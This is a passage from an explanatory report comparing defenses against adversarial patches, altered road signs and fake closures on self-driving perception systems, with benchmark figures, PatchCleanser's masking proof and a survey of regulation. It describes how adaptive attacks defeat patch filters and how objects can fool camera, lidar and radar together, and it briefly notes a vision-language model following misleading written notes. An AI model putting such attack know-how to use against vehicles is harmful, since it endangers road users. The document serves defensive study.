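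*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defenses of this general kind on 11 detectors, using 94 types of patch computed on the detectors themselves. Without a defense, average precision for detecting people was 31 percent. NutNet raised it to 77 percent, and PAD and NAPGuard came within a point of that. The three differed more in speed. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 35 mph would travel about 470 metres. NutNet took about 70 milliseconds, still longer than the 50 milliseconds between images from a camera recording 20 a second.

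Patches that looked like natural pictures mostly escaped removal. Against two such designs, SAC improved the score by less than 0.2 points, and even NutNet improved it by only 7 and 10 points. However, these patches were weak attacks, and undefended detectors still scored 71 to 73 percent against them. Making a patch look natural therefore seems to weaken the attack.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 types of patch and photographed them with a phone at up to nine metres. Defenses that worked on digital images generally worked on these photographs too, but they did worst when the camera faced the patch almost directly, which is how a driver usually approaches a sign. PAD did worse than many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches, so a car using such a filter could remove a pedestrian from the image.

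### Attacks designed around the defense

An attacker who knows about a defense D can optimize the pattern against f(D(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ), so the pattern must both survive the filter and fool the detector. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. It is the right test for a defense that a manufacturer intends to use for years, because attackers may learn about the defense.

Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass, and LGS failed once the attacker added a penalty for abrupt pixel changes, because smooth patches can also fool a detector. PAD and DIFFender held up well. Zheng and colleagues explain that PAD's complexity and DIFFender's random steps make the gradient hard to compute, but this protection may last only until someone finds a good approximation.

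They also rated Jedi as fairly resistant, because an attacker who lowers a patch's entropy also weakens the attack. The PBCAT tests support this for patches, where Jedi was the best of the ten defenses without adversarial training, but its score fell to 2.3 percent or lower against the clothing patterns. LGS did worse against an adaptive patch than no defense, scoring 24.1 percent compared with 37.3. Li and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, but scores against clothing fell too uniformly for one badly configured competitor to be the explanation.

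None of the nine removal methods in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark combined speed, accuracy on printed patches and clear resistance to attacks adapted to the defense. NutNet did best against ordinary attacks but was more vulnerable than DIFFender to adaptive ones, and PAD was too slow.

### How PatchCleanser proves its answer

A certified defense proves that no pattern up to a stated size can change the output on a given image, even if the attacker knows everything about the defense. The best-known example, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), covers parts of the image with blank squares and checks whether the image classifier's answer changes.

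The masks have to be placed so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the spacing s and mask width m are:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉

m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks. A patch that sticks out of one mask lies entirely within a neighbouring one.

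Suppose a sticker makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. PatchCleanser makes 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask, and classifies them all. If every copy gets the same label, PatchCleanser returns that label. Here the labels disagree, because most copies still show the sticker and are labeled "speed limit", while the copy whose mask covers the sticker is labeled "stop".

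PatchCleanser then tests each label that disagrees with the majority. It keeps the mask that produced the label and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 results match the label, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise it discards the label and tests the next. If no label passes, it returns the majority label.

The proof needs one condition, which is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If that holds, a patch can't win:

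- A wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round, because one mask hides the patch and restores the right label.
- A wrong dissenting label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and breaks the agreement.
- The right label always survives if it is in the minority, because its first mask has already hidden the patch and the second masks only cover parts of a clean image.

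The software certifies a test image by checking all the pairs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser labeled 83.9 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8 percent for the same classifier without it. It certified 62.1 percent of the images against any square patch covering 2 percent of the image. About 22 percent were labeled correctly when clean but had no guarantee, though an attacker could not necessarily fool the classifier on all of them.

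In its most accurate form, the procedure took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a vehicle at 35 mph travels about 10 metres. With fewer masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3 percent. These times are from 2021, and several processors can work on the masked copies at once.

### What the proof leaves out

If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, a patch covering 2 percent of the image is a square with sides of about 11 centimetres. Zhao and colleagues' stickers covered 20 to 25 percent of a sign. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 20.5 percent against a single square covering a quarter of the image. Splitting the same area into smaller patches also helps the attacker. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2 percent against one 2 percent patch but 45.8 percent against two 1 percent patches.

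Some signs could never be certified. If a 30 sign differs from an 80 sign only in its first digit, a mask over that digit hides the difference, and the condition for the proof fails. No defense that uses only the sign itself could do better, because a patch could cover the same digit.

The proof also doesn't cover a poster placed over a whole sign, since any mask that hides the poster hides the sign too. A painted road is usually too large for the masks, and lane detection isn't classification. If a billboard shows a stop sign, the model would label every masked copy "stop sign" and the procedure would confirm that label, even though the sign doesn't apply to traffic. A few printed words would count as a patch if they were small enough, but a vision-language model produces a plan or a sentence, which the voting procedure wasn't designed to compare.

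The guarantee also covers only labeled test images. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual images in deployment. A car has no correct labels to check against, so 62.1 percent is an estimate of how often the defense would hold on images like those in the test.

### Certified defenses since 2021

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, placed so that several cover each possible patch position. It reports 75.5 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2 percent patch, compared with 62.1 percent for PatchCleanser. This would be a large advance, but the guarantee looks doubtful. With six masks covering the patch, the procedure returns a label that appears exactly six times when the masked copies disagree. An attacker who controls the other copies might make a wrong label appear six times too. The paper's theorems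 prove that the masks cover the patch, but they don't prove that the vote then gives the right label. It is also unclear how much computation the single round saves, because the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for these settings, while PatchCleanser starts with 36.

A car's software does not know whether an image already contains a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the earlier masking methods can never certify an image on which a patch has changed the answer. Those methods issue a certificate only if the masked copies of the image produce the same answer, but the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, so the copies disagree. MRCert combines up to four masks and can certify some of these images. On attacked ImageNet images that fooled the unprotected classifier, it gave the right label with a certificate in 35.1 percent of cases for patches 16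 pixels wide and 24.8 percent for patches 32 pixels wide.

MRCert is a real step towards use on the road, but it is slow. Certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. The certificate also assumes at most one patch. It confirms only that the patch has not changed the classifier's answer, so MRCert can certify a wrong answer if the classifier would have misread the clean image.

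A defense can guarantee an alarm more easily than a correct answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extended the guaranteed alarm to images that the classifier mislabels or labels inconsistently under masks. In driver assistance, an alarm could hand the decision to the driver. In a robotaxi, anyone who can trigger the alarm with a sticker may be able to stop the car, much as the San Francisco activists did with cones.

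Cars need certified detectors more than certified classifiers, but results for detectors are weaker. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) makes partial progress by extending PatchCleanser to classifiers that give an image several labels.

Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defenses for object detectors, DetectorGuard and the later ObjectSeeker, under favorable conditions that limited the number and size of patches. Against a single patch, the two detectors tested reached between 68 and 72 percent average precision with these defenses, and 86 and 87 percent with NutNet, which offers no proof of robustness. The comparison slightly favors NutNet because the attack did not adapt to the defenses, and NutNet's advantage could shrink if it did.

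Evidence conflicts on how well ObjectSeeker handles multiple patches. It lost less than half a point in Zheng and colleagues' test when a second patch was added, but *DisPatch* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker's performance fell significantly on images in which several people carried patches. ObjectSeeker's proof assumes a single patch. Zheng and colleagues add that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches, which is a serious problem on streets with many stickers.

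### Tests on vehicles and on harmless art

The main tests of PBCAT, the removal methods and PatchCleanser did not use a moving vehicle or production system. Among them, only the phone photographs and the four clothing videos showed printed attacks. The PatchCleanser, CertMask and MRCert results come from digital images. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack detector on complete driving programs, but only in the CARLA simulator. The attacks were blur, electromagnetic interference and digitally inserted ghost objects, none of them printed. The paper leaves tests on real vehicles for later work.

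These tests also don't measure false alarms on ordinary graffiti or murals. This is a serious gap, because a filter that looks for sharp contrast or unusual texture would probably react to a lot of street art. Deleting a mural from an image would be harmless in itself, but the filter could do harm if it deleted the patterned coat of a person standing in front of the mural, and PAD already tends to mistake people for patches.

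The three families of defense would probably respond differently to markings that are not meant as attacks. PatchCleanser always returns a label, so a harmless sticker may only slow it down, whereas a system built to raise alarms may raise a false one. PatchCleanser's masks could even help with accidental damage, because its proof allows any content in the patch, including a bird dropping or a sticker. They could not help with the graffiti in the Zagreb test, which covered the symbols the cars needed to read. With PBCAT, a form of adversarial training, the detector's score on clean simulated scenes rose from 86 to 92.5 percent. That result gives no sign that the training made the detector less reliable, but the scenes were not chosen to test harmless markings.

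### Rare scenes and larger models

The more obvious remedy for incidental errors is to train on the scenes that cause them. The closest evidence comes from tests with patches. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their varied collection, average precision against a clothing pattern missing from that collection rose from 4 to 71 percent. Another method improved only from 18 to 22 percent on the same pattern. Varied training data can therefore help with unfamiliar alterations, but not reliably, and neither result involves a billboard or a work zone.

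Real examples are also scarce. A scene that occurs once in 10 million miles would have appeared about 27 times in Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Engineers can add simulated copies, but the model may learn to recognize the simulation. Training on rare scenes can also replace one error with another. This may have happened with the Tesla lane detector that handled broken lines well but mistook a few stickers for a line.

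Newer models are not consistently better at resisting patches. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, successive versions of YOLO improved steadily against patches computed on them, from 22 percent average precision for YOLOv2 to 65 percent for YOLOv7. But Deformable DETR, a transformer newer than several of the YOLO versions, scored under 5 percent. PatchCleanser did benefit from a better base model. Its certified accuracy was nine points higher with a vision transformer than with an older convolutional network, although their accuracy on clean images differed by only about two points.

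Making a model larger does not eliminate errors of meaning either. In the smart-glasses test, the largest Qwen model followed misleading notes more than twice as often as a smaller Qwen model. But a larger model may well recognize that a stop sign is part of a billboard, which requires knowledge of the scene that a small detector lacks. Measuring this would require testing the same models on a collection of real billboards, murals and badly marked closures before and after enlarging or retraining them.

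## Defenses in the vehicle, on the road and in law

A car can check its model's output against earlier images, a stored map and other sensors, and in some fleets a person in an office can check it too. Road authorities can repair signs and markings or make them easier for machines to read, and governments can punish tampering or regulate vehicles.

### Consistency over time

A car that remembers signs until it has passed them is better protected against attacks that hide signs, but it also remembers false ones. For example, a stop sign shown briefly on a digital billboard could stay in the car's memory after it disappears. Wang and colleagues proved that hiding a sign from a car with this design is never easier than making a false one appear, and calculated that the success rates of the two attacks can differ by more than 90 percentage points.

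A manufacturer can reduce this risk by having the car store a sign only after several detections, but that makes real signs easier to hide, so no setting is best against both hiding and appearing attacks. For example, if a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and a hiding attack works at each chance with 90 percent probability, the attack succeeds in 35 percent of approaches when the car stores a sign after one detection and in 93 percent when it needs three. For an appearing attack that works at each chance with 10 percent probability, the same change reduces the success rate from 65 to 7 percent.

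Software can also check whether images agree with each other. Sahu and colleagues tested a detector in simulation that compares three overlapping camera views and two consecutive images, then labels the scene as normal or as one of three attacks it has learned. This can catch interference that distorts one camera or one moment. It should do little against a sticker on a sign, because every camera records the sticker. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could respond to an alarm by stopping safely, but a false alarm would then stop it unnecessarily.

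Checks on motion work better against painted walls and against signs carried on other vehicles.

### Stored maps

A map is most useful for permanent signs, because it can show where a stolen stop sign should be or cast doubt on one pictured on a billboard. It cannot distinguish genuine temporary signs from fake ones.

When the map and the camera disagree about a speed limit, the software has to choose which to use. If the camera misreads 1 percent of signs and 0.1 percent of speed limits have changed since the last map update, only about 9 percent of disagreements reflect a real change, so the car should usually use the map. If roadworks have changed 10 percent of the limits in an area, about 92 percent of disagreements there reflect a real change, so the car should use the camera. Choosing correctly therefore requires current information about roadworks, which an old map does not show.

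Frequent updates to speed limit data help. Euro NCAP gives cars two of its 40 vehicle-assistance points for streaming the data continuously, and one point for updating it over the air at least every quarter. Roadworks that last six weeks could begin and end between two quarterly updates.

Cars can also report changes to a shared map, but a false sign could then affect cars that have never passed it. Waiting for reports from several cars offers limited protection if they all run the same software.

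### Sensor fusion

Khan, Islam and Hasan describe two main ways to combine sensor data. In early fusion, one network receives raw or lightly processed data from all the sensors. In late fusion, separate software finds objects in each sensor's data, and a later step matches the results.

Late fusion needs a rule for when sensors disagree. Suppose an alteration makes the camera miss an object 90 percent of the time, and lidar independently misses it 2 percent of the time. A car that reacts if either sensor detects the object will miss it in 1.8 percent of cases, while a car that requires both will miss it in about 90 percent. Requiring both works better against false objects. If a picture fools the camera 90 percent of the time and lidar 1 percent of the time, the car that requires both will react to it in 0.9 percent of cases, and the car that needs only one will react in about 90 percent.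 The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian despite having radar seems to have reacted to the camera alone.

Neither rule helps much with the text on a sign, because lidar can detect a painted wall but cannot tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign.

In early fusion, one bad sensor can spoil the combined result. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that distorting only the camera image severely impaired object detection and distance estimation, even at moderate strength. A large change in the camera data can dominate the combined data. In Sahu and colleagues' simulations, camera attacks cut driving scores by up to 99 percent even though the other sensors worked normally. These attacks distorted whole images, so they do not show that a sticker could have the same effect.

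### Objects that fool several sensors

Some attacks target more than one sensor at once. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Yulong Cao and colleagues carried out the first physical attack of this kind in 2021. Their 3D-printed objects misled camera and lidar together and evaded every fusion detector in their tests. In 2024, Zhu, Miao and colleagues attacked camera, lidar and radar simultaneously with objects covered in reflective material such as metal foil. Khan, Islam and Hasan list real-world tests for that attack too.

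These results show that fusion can fail, but the attacks have limited uses. Neither attack changes a sign's message, and to make a car hit an undetected object, someone has to put a solid object in its path, which would also endanger human drivers.

There is little evidence about either attacks on sensor fusion or its value as a defense. Of the 48 papers from 2019 to 2025 that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed, seven concern attacks on fusion, and only four describe coordinated attacks on several sensors. Fifteen of the 48 include real-world tests. Sixteen propose fusion as a defense, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

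Khan, Islam and Hasan also demonstrated an attack, but only on recorded data. They pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and added a matching cluster of lidar points, to imitate the effect of an infrared laser and a device that sends false lidar signals, neither of which they built. The software detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car. The test may not show a weakness in fusion, because they describe the model they used, PointPillars, as a lidar detector, and the false lidar points alone could have fooled it. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) uses the same kind of simulation and also leaves the hardware for future work.

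*Agent-OBJ* (2026) uses solid objects to mislead detectors. Its method needs only the confidence scores of the detectors it attacks, which is less information than a white-box attack requires, but the owner of a production car cannot normally read those scores. The paper reports that the objects also work on other perception systems. It also notes that noise, distance and beam pattern can make real lidar return quite different points from simulated lidar.

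### Remote assistance

A remote worker can recognize a prank cone or an improvised detour that confuses the software, but cannot help with a hidden sign if the car never sends a request. The worker also relies on the car's cameras, so a convincing fake closure notice could mislead both the worker and the software.

Help can also take time. Waymo has about 70 remote staff for 3,000 vehicles. If every vehicle asked for help at once and each request took two minutes, the last vehicle would wait almost an hour and a half. An error that affected the whole fleet might cause such a queue, though a single blocked street would not.

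Regulators are beginning to count on remote help. Proposed guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks regulations, would let manufacturers use remote intervention to handle instructions from police and other road-safety staff, including instructions on written signs. This could help with the hand signals and traffic breaks that Waymo's cars misunderstood, but only if the car first recognizes that someone is instructing it.

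### Better signs and markings

Road authorities can remove an alteration, which also helps human drivers. They can replace a defaced sign without knowing who defaced it or how any car's software works, but every car that passes before the repair may make the same error. Fleets could shorten that delay by reporting signs that are on their maps but that their cameras no longer detect.

Minnesota's trial with real vehicles supports repainting worn lane lines and adding dotted lines across ramps. US federal rules gave road agencies until September 2026 to adopt a method for keeping lane lines reflective at night. On most busier roads with limits of 35 mph or more, the minimum is 50 millicandelas per square metre per lux in dry conditions. The rule is meant for human drivers, but cameras also need contrast. The rule does not cover wet roads or the marks that old lines leave at roadworks.

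A more ambitious defense is to add a machine-readable code to signs. *Reliable Smart Road Signs* (2019) considers codes that could be visible only in infrared. Error correction lets software recover the message when dirt or a sticker damages part of the code. But drivers cannot see an infrared code, so an attacker could change much more of it than of a normal sign without anyone noticing. The paper therefore adds a test that can reject a code containing too many errors.

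A digital signature can prove who made a sign, which error correction cannot do. The road authority would sign a message containing the speed limit, the sign's position and the direction it faces, and the car would check the signature with the authority's public key. The message must include the position because anyone could photograph a valid code and put up a copy elsewhere. A signed code would let the car detect a false sign or an altered digit, but not the removal of a sign.

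Such a code may be too detailed to read in time. A common type of signature takes 512 bits. With another 100 bits for the message, the code needs a grid of about 25 by 25 cells, even without error correction. If each cell must be two pixels wide, the code must be 50 pixels wide in the image. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels could then read a code 75 centimetres wide only from 15 metres or closer, by the camera formula L/D = s/f, but a car at 35 mph needs at least 20 metres to stop. A radio message, or a short code that refers to an entry in a signed map, would avoid this problem.

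The transition to signed signs is harder, because a car can reject unsigned signs only once nearly all genuine signs carry a signature. Until then, an attacker can put up an unsigned sign. Car parks are easier because one operator controls the whole site. A 2026 European Commission amendment allows automated valet parking to use external equipment such as location markers and sensors.

### Digital notices of closures

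A digital notice can keep a car off a closed road even if its cameras miss every cone. In the United States, the Work Zone Data Exchange gives road agencies a common format for publishing such notices. In Europe, Euro NCAP gives a small reward to cars that exchange warnings through a shared cloud service or by direct radio. A car that sends and receives construction-zone warnings earns 0.3 of the 40 vehicle-assistance points, or 0.35 if it uses both channels.

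Notices can also be wrong about whether a road is open, because a crew may start late, finish early or move the cones. Nobody can publish a notice in advance for a police traffic break.

Advance information may not be enough, since Waymo's cars entered more closed freeways after the company began identifying planned closures. The published accounts do not show whether road agencies had announced those closures, or whether the information failed to reach the cars.

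### Laws against tampering

Ordinary traffic law already covers many deliberate alterations. Section 21464 of California's Vehicle Code forbids people without authority from defacing an official sign or attaching anything to it, and sets heavier penalties if someone is injured or killed. Section 21465 forbids displaying an imitation of an official sign in view of a highway. Neither offense requires proof that the sign misled a machine.

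The law in England and Wales is harder to apply to machine errors. Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offense, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to interfere with traffic equipment if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A few stickers that leave a sign legible might not seem dangerous. However, the court must also consider what the accused knew, and someone who had computed a pattern to make cars miss the sign would know why it was dangerous.

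Penalties may deter some pranks and theft, but they have no effect on worn paint or a badly marked closure, and they are hard to enforce if nobody notices the alteration.

### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for vehicles. An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including false radio messages from roadside equipment. Vehicles must verify that the messages they receive are authentic. The list therefore covers a forged message announcing a speed limit of 80 but not a 30 sign altered to look like an 80.

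The annex's closest entries to altered signs are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example of manipulation is holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor, and its remedy is to prevent unauthorized access, which is impossible for a sign on a public road. For some kinds of data manipulation, the annex also suggests comparing information from different sources. The list is a baseline, so a manufacturer could add altered signs to its own assessment.

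ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot handle a situation. Manufacturers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as worn lane lines, and assess the remaining risk. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats. It clearly covers a mural or a confusing work site, but a sticker computed to mislead perception may be covered by neither ISO 21448 nor Regulation 155, because it is a deliberate attack that the regulation does not list.

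UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. Its track tests concentrate on lane keeping, obstacles and vehicles that cut in. The EU's 2022 rules for approving driverless vehicles reuse some of these scenarios and add others, such as turning across traffic, crossing pedestrians and toll stations. The EU's minimum set of test scenarios contains no altered signs or markings.

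Manufacturers must also create scenarios for "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", including failures of any remote assistance the vehicle depends on. Graffiti on a sign is foreseeable, and after years of published attacks, a sticker computed to mislead perception arguably is too. The manufacturer chooses how to generate these scenarios but must document the method, and authorities can run their own tests. The rules also require tests of the most relevant scenarios, which should include roadworks if the vehicle will drive through them.

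The newest rules leave even more to the manufacturer. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of two texts under separate treaties. The first, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of a notice dated 30 July, according to the United Nations (2026). The second is a global technical regulation, which each country is expected to start bringing into national law, in whole or in part, or give notice that it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

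Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring in use than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the draft technical regulation sets no numerical performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. A manufacturer therefore does not have to fit lidar or use detailed maps if it can justify its design without them.

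None of these rules appears to prescribe a test with a stickered or defaced sign. This flexibility can be useful, because manufacturers could tune their software to a fixed set of test stickers and attackers could choose others. But without a common test, regulators and buyers cannot compare how well different cars cope. Testing every car on the same few defaced signs and confusing closures would at least reveal large differences. Future rules may cover work zones more specifically, because an October 2026 NHTSA paper on GlobalAutoRegs lists work-zone operations and remote assistance as possible further chapters.

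### Recalls and software updates

A recall comes only after an error has appeared, but a software update can then reach a whole fleet quickly. Waymo's June update took only three weeks, but its cars kept entering closed freeways, so a completed recall does not prove that the repair works. Privately owned cars with older hardware, like those that misread the sign McAfee altered with tape, may get no repair.

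Good records would make it easier to tell whether a repair worked. EU rules require driverless vehicles to store the software version with each recorded event, so investigators can check whether an error continued after an update.

### Evidence for each defense

In the table, "production" means that the defense is in use on the road or was tested on a production car, whether or not it worked. "Simulation" includes calculations and tests on stored images, and "none" means no known test. The table has no column for misleading words because the only test results are for defenses inside the model, mostly on photographs.

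| Defense | Hidden or altered real sign | False or misplaced sign | Misleading paint | Closed road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses inside the model | Simulation: some protection, mostly for other objects | None | None | None |
| Memory for signs | Production: in use, benefit only calculated | Simulation: makes the error more likely | None | None |
| Stored map or route | Production: in use, no published results | Production: in use, no published results | Simulation: a route check blocked steering patches | Production: cars still entered closures |
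| Sensor fusion | None | Production: a Tesla with radar still stopped | Field trial: one car with lidar stopped at a painted wall | Production: cars with lidar still entered closures |
| Remote assistance | None | None | None | Production: cars still entered closures |
| Maintenance and marking standards | None | None | Field trial: cars drifted where lines were worn or missing | None |
| Signed signs | None | None | None | None |
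| Digital closure notices | None | None | None | Production: entries continued |
| Penalties for tampering | None | None | None | None |
| Recalls and software updates | None | Production: Tesla reportedly fixed one logo error | None | Production: entries continued |
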